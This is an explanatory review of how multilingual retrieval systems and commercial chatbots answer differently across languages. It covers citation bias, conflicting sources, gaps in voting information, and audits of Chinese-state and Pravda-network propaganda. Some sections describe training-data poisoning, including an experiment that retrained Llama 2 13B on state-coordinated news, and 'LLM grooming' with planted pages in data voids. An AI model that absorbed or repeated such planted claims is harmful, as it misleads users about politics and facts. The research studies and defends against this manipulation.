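
An early study, *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025), concluded that language preference often leads to inaccurate answers. It measured a search system's preference by how often the system returned documents in each language. Park and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects how common each language is among the candidate documents, with a correlation above 0.99. When they adjusted for this and for where the answers were, most of the apparent preference for English disappeared. For Korean questions, the score for English documents fell from 44.4 to 37.7, while the score for Korean documents rose from 42.2 to 43.4. The exact figures are uncertain because the factors they adjusted for tend to rise and fall together. The adjustment also doesn't change the search results themselves, so a Korean speaker may still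 get many English pages.

Passages in the user's language seem to help the model. In an experiment for *MLAIRE* (2026), replacing an English passage with an equivalent one in the question's language made answers more accurate and more likely to be in that language. *XRAG* (2025) reports that all the models tested lost accuracy when they answered non-English questions from English documents, and that they sometimes replied in English to German or Chinese questions.

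A model that has found the right documents may still cite the wrong one. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, had a model write short reports in English from English documents, and kept 792 statements whose citations they had verified. They then translated only the cited document and asked six other models to fill in the citation. The table shows how often four of them chose the right document.

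| Language of the cited document | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 62.1% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Bengali | 56.6% | 65.4% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 53.0% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Average accuracy across all six models fell by 8 points for Spanish documents and 24 for Swahili ones. Ki and colleagues call this a preference for English, but the models may simply have read Swahili less well. Matching an English statement to an English document is also easier, since the two may share words. When the question and the report were in another language, the models most often did best with a cited document in that language.

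In a harder test, each model received one relevant document and one irrelevant one. The models cited the irrelevant document more often when it was in English and the relevant one was in another language. A model could therefore receive a Swahili article that alone contains the answer and still cite an English page that doesn't support the claim.

### When sources in two languages disagree

Wikipedia editions sometimes contradict each other, so a search across several may return conflicting passages. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested how six models choose between such passages, using 898 questions about people, places and other named things in ten languages. They recorded each model's answers from memory, then showed it one false passage in the same language. On average, the models kept their correct answers only 13% of the time. The instructions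 told them to answer from the passage, which explains some of this. But a RAG system usually gives similar instructions, so an error in a small edition could replace a right answer the model already had.

Next, they gave each model a true passage in one language and a false one in another. The language of the question strongly affected which passage the model followed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the answer in memory in both languages, it answered correctly 80% of the time if the question matched the language of the true passage, and 38% if it matched the language of the false one. When it had the answer in memory in neither language, the figures were 65% and 17%. (A caption in the paper describes these groups as pairs of true and false passages, but the main text describes them as states of the model's memory, which fits the numbers better.) All six models showed the same pattern. A Swahili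 speaker may therefore get a wrong date from the Swahili article even if the system has also found the right date in English.

On these questions, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected the models' errors better than passages in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the first three languages' use of the Latin alphabet, which makes the names easier to match.

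An honest answer would mention the disagreement, but these models had to reply with a single name. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, instead gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, short Chinese and English passages and asked it to report any conflict. It reported 74% of the conflicts. However, the passages contained phrases such as "the answer is", which made the task so easy that a simple pattern-matching program got everything right. When the researchers removed those phrases, the model reported 62% of the conflicts. Their method, which extracts an answer from each document separately, reported every conflict in the easy version and 58% in the harder one.

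The 62% comes from one small model and about fifty conflicts, so a current chatbot may do much better. However, the prompt included an explicit question about conflicts, which chatbot users rarely ask.

### What English sources can't supply

The gains from translating questions show that English pages help with widely documented subjects. But these tests, like many described earlier, favour such subjects. Park and colleagues used questions that were originally in English. Annan and colleagues kept only Twi questions for which annotators had found an answer in English Wikipedia, so their test can't measure how often an English search would fail for Twi speakers.

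Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out questions tied to a particular region or culture. They report that for several languages, about 20% of these questions had the marked page only in the local edition, with shares ranging from 7% for Chinese to 25% for Russian. These percentages match simple fractions such as one in fifteen and one in four, so the groups may have been very small. If no English page records a fact, translating the question into English won't help find it. INCLUDE-2.0 suggests that the need to search local-language pages is real, because models did worst on its exam questions about facts documented mainly in local sources.

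Translating a question into English can also lose the local name needed to find the right page. DELTA, which adds local names to the English translation, found the right passage for 1,235 of 16,828 queries where searching with the translation alone had missed it. It got those names from GPT-4o-mini, which may not know the local name of an obscure Yorùbá town. Wikidata's labels and aliases could supply the names instead, but only where editors have filled them in.

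English sources also bring the emphasis of the English edition. A system that searches only in English may hide the dispute over Popov and Marconi from a Russian speaker. A citation to an English page is of limited use to someone who can't read English, because they can't check the answer against it, even if the answer is correct and well supported.

### When the search finds nothing useful

If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, a model can say so, answer from memory or make something up. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) introduced a test of this in 18 languages, using questions with no relevant retrieved passages. GPT-4 answered 35.5% of them, Llama 3 8B answered 26.8%, and Mixtral answered 17.4%. Several older models answered more than 80%. All these answers are counted as hallucinations, although some may have been correct and drawn from memory. The models date from 2023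 and 2024, and no known study gives newer rates by language.

Surprisingly, the rates were lowest in Swahili and Yorùbá. The researchers suggest that searching a small Wikipedia returns passages so far off the subject that a model can easily reject them. A larger edition is more likely to return a page that looks relevant but lacks the answer, such as one about a similar town. If they are right, adding English pages to a Yorùbá search could make the model answer more often when it shouldn't, because the search would return more of these misleading pages.

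Falling back on memory when a search finds nothing is riskier outside English. On the questions about named things that Zhao and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 60% correctly from memory in English, 50% in Swahili and 42% in Bengali. An answer from memory can still be honest if the model says that the search found nothing and expresses suitable doubt. Without that warning, a user may assume the answer came from the search.

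Models can also invent answers even when the documents contain the right one. In the harder version of the test by Kang and colleagues, 19% of the small model's replies included an answer that matched nothing the documents supported, compared with 8% in the easy version. Some of these may have been rewordings of supported answers that the automatic scoring missed. When the researchers grouped the passages by language before showing them to the model, it reported slightly more conflicts, but the share of replies with unsupported answers rose to 30%.

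## What chatbots in use tell people in different languages

The answers people get from ChatGPT or Gemini are the combined result of training, tuning and web search. An audit can show what these chatbots tell people in each language, but rarely why, because outsiders can't remove a set of articles or a training step and repeat the questions.

### Voting rules in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on voting in ten US states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organization. Each state had 15 ordinary questions, such as whether people can vote by mail, and five that contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim. In June 2026, each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, for a total of 2,400 answers.

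Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources, and the table shows how many were accurate and complete. For Gemini, Grok and Sonnet, the report gives only the size of the drop, so their Spanish figures are estimates.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
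| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

About 10 points of the 16-point gap came from incomplete or unclear answers. The other 6 came from outdated or wrong ones, which rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. A typical incomplete answer left out a deadline or didn't mention that a voter without identification can cast a provisional ballot. A voter who relies on such an answer can lose their vote even though every claim in it may be true, so a factuality score would not reflect the problem.

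De la Fuente and colleagues also note that the models often gave a definite answer when the rule depended on circumstances or had recently changed. This false certainty is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy, but the report doesn't measure whether it was more common in Spanish.

The spread in scores between models hints at the cause of their errors. In Arizona, no model scored above 70%, and most gave the same outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that differences between the models mattered more there. A shortage of Spanish pages can't fully explain the language gap either, because all six models could search the same web, yet GPT-5.5 lost 7 points in Spanish and three others lost more than 20.

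According to ISD, one of the report's authors suggested a shortage of Spanish sources as a possible reason, but the report itself emphasizes omission more than missing knowledge. Some models may also have searched less often in Spanish. On questions based on misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers cited no source, compared with about 3% in English. On ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten of the Spanish answers that cited no source were complete.

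The models refuted the misleading claims themselves almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). News outlets and fact-checkers had covered many of these claims at length. But rejecting a famous falsehood is also easier than listing every deadline and exception, so the comparison doesn't prove that better coverage narrowed the gap between the languages.

The figures for single models are rough. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions per language, so GPT-5.5's drop amounts to about 11 answers. ISD tested five of the models through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use. It also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. The Spanish questions weren't always exact translations; the one about voting by mail in Michigan, for example, left out whether voters must request a ballot before every election, which was part of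 the English version.

### Hindi news and English Wikipedia

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying a cause, and it involves Wikipedia directly. The audit tested how accurately six commercial systems with web search answered questions about the news over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions about new articles from each of six BBC services, and the researchers asked the questions in that service's language. Every system did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with between 89% and 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

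For every Hindi question, the BBC had published the answer in Hindi, usually within the previous day, so a lack of Hindi text about the events can't explain the gap. The chatbots often failed to find that text. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details. Across all six languages, more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When the chatbots found the right source, they almost always answered correctly.

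This is the opposite of the result from searching with translated questions, where English pages closed much of the gap. The results probably differ because the questions were about different kinds of facts. English Wikipedia is a good source on a famous person, but it is unlikely to give the hour of a car crash in Kanpur, which was one of the Hindi questions.

That example also shows that part of the 10-point gap may come from harder questions in Hindi, because each language had its own questions. One of the English ones asked which city would host peace talks between Ukraine and Russia, a fact that news outlets everywhere report. The BBC is also easy for search systems to find, so the chatbots may do worse on stories that only a local newspaper covers. Multiple choice also raises scores. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average.

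### When a state shapes the text

Chinese has a large Wikipedia and an enormous amount of other text online, but a chatbot can still mislead people in Chinese if much of that text presents one side. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six studies to trace this effect from websites through training data to chatbots.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared overlapping runs of five words to find Chinese documents that shared phrasing with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. According to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority,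 such text is 41 times as common in the collection as Chinese Wikipedia. That would put Wikipedia at roughly 0.04% of the Chinese documents, so doubling its size would still leave it far less common than the state-linked text.

Companies might remove state media text before training, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized it. They gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text.

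In the next study, researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, further on state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 added documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country. Other Chinese media had a smaller effect, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, and general Chinese web text had a much smaller one. However, the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, so the same documents scattered through a full training run would probably have less effect.

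The evidence on commercial chatbots comes from asking them the same question in two languages. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was no different from chance, so a generally more positive tone in Chinese can't explain the result. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

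Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models whose answers were friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Those audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on his site, solomonmg, that every current model they retested still shows this difference, and that the newer models complete state media phrases much more often than the older ones did.

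The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country. Models answered questions about each country's politics in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government. In the rerun with current models and 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favouring the government was −0.89. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways.

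These comparisons use English as the baseline, and English writing about China may have its own slant, so a more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate. But when a model calls China an autocracy in one language and a democracy in another, readers of either answer don't learn that the description is disputed, as with Popov and Marconi.

State media can also reach users through search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people asked AI systems questions in their country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Across 16 countries, the systems cited state-controlled outlets about as often as their share of web traffic would predict, but cited comparable commercial outlets only 0.61 times as often as predicted. The imbalance in these countries therefore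 seems to come more from citing independent outlets too little than from citing state-controlled ones too much. Paywalls or blocks on AI companies' crawlers might be one reason.

Thin coverage and a press shaped by the state call for different remedies. One good article could supply a missing fact about a Yorùbá town, but it would do little against an official phrase that appears in thousands of places in a model's training data. The model may treat the copies as independent sources, as it may with errors that bots copy across articles. According to UC San Diego, only about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to ordinary web pages.

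### Filling a gap with false pages

Propagandists can also exploit thin coverage. Suppose a subject has 100 reliable pages in English and two in a smaller language. If someone publishes 20 false pages in each language, those pages will make up 17% of the English total and 91% of the total in the smaller language. A search system that returns five passages in the smaller language could easily return five false ones, and a developer who collects web pages for training would take in the same mix. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void, and call the deliberate planting of text for models to learn "LLM grooming".

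The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites spreading pro-Russian stories. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these sites in 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that the network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, relying heavily on machine translation. Some Wikipedia articles link to its sites, which gives the false stories a second way into training data and search results and lends them Wikipedia's credibility.

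Other operations imitate local newspapers. Lawfare describes two Russian fronts called the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", whose stories the leading chatbots failed to recognize as propaganda.

### Planted claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has compared how often chatbots repeat false claims in different languages. Its most recent comparison, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. Lin and Blachez asked each chatbot two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones.

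| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

(The two Mandarin figures average about 32%, slightly below the reported total.)

The subject made more difference than the language. Moving from a Western subject to a Taiwanese one raised the rate by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin, while moving from English to Mandarin raised it by 10 points or less. In the Nigerian statistics, too, the country in the question mattered more than the language. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media fill the gap. This fits the high rate in English better than the rate in Mandarin, because Taiwan has its own active Mandarin-language press. In Mandarin, the chatbots may have found reliable reports but ranked them below official ones.

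In one case, Mistral's chatbot was asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, it said no credible evidence supported the claim, but in Mandarin it said the claim was true and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Someone reading only the Mandarin answer would see no sign that the claim was disputed, and people often rely on answers that sound confident.

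Each chatbot's results are based on only 20 answers per language. Meta AI gave two false answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The tested products also included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old by July 2026.

An earlier audit covered more languages but counted non-answers as failures, so its failure rates don't measure how often the chatbots misled users. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese for ten chatbots. French had the lowest rate of the seven languages, at 34%, according to NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025).

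All the languages in these two audits have large Wikipedias. The danger should be greatest in languages with few reliable pages on any topic, but nothing here measures it in Yorùbá or Swahili.

### How often an ordinary user would meet one

Such audits deliberately test for planted claims, so their rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots repeat these claims in ordinary use. If one question in 10,000 touched on a planted claim and a chatbot repeated it a third of the time, one answer in 30,000 would contain one.

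Results also depend on the choice of prompts. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) responded to a NewsGuard report that chatbots repeated Pravda network claims in 33% of answers. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. All 34 came from ten narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

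Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who publishes stories on a neglected subject is exploiting a void, and may have created the subject by inventing an event. The test is better evidence that the tactic fails wherever reliable reporting exists. It used only English prompts, and English has the most reporting, so chatbots could cite such sites in a larger share of answers in other languages.

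More recent results in English also suggest the problem is limited. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. They also left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. That may be true of users overall but not of Mandarin speakers who follow Taiwanese politics.

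### What developers disclose

Mistral told NewsGuard that, to keep propaganda out, it filters disinformation sources from its training data, blocks untrustworthy sites during searches, and works with partners because reliability varies across languages. Its chatbot still repeated the false claims twice as often in Mandarin as in English.

TildeOpen's developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training text in every language, and also filtered Russian text by topic. A list of banned sites can't catch stories reposted on other sites. In CulturaX, a list of known government and news sites would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the documents that matched Chinese state media. Filtering by topic could catch some reposted stories, but it risks removing honest Russian writing on the same subjects.

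Anthropic lists its multilingual tests of Claude Opus 5 under capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* acknowledges that people ask ChatGPT in their preferred languages how to register and where to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that developers check whether answers in other languages are as complete as the English ones. They doubt that the Spanish gap will close by itself as models improve, because most of it came from omissions.
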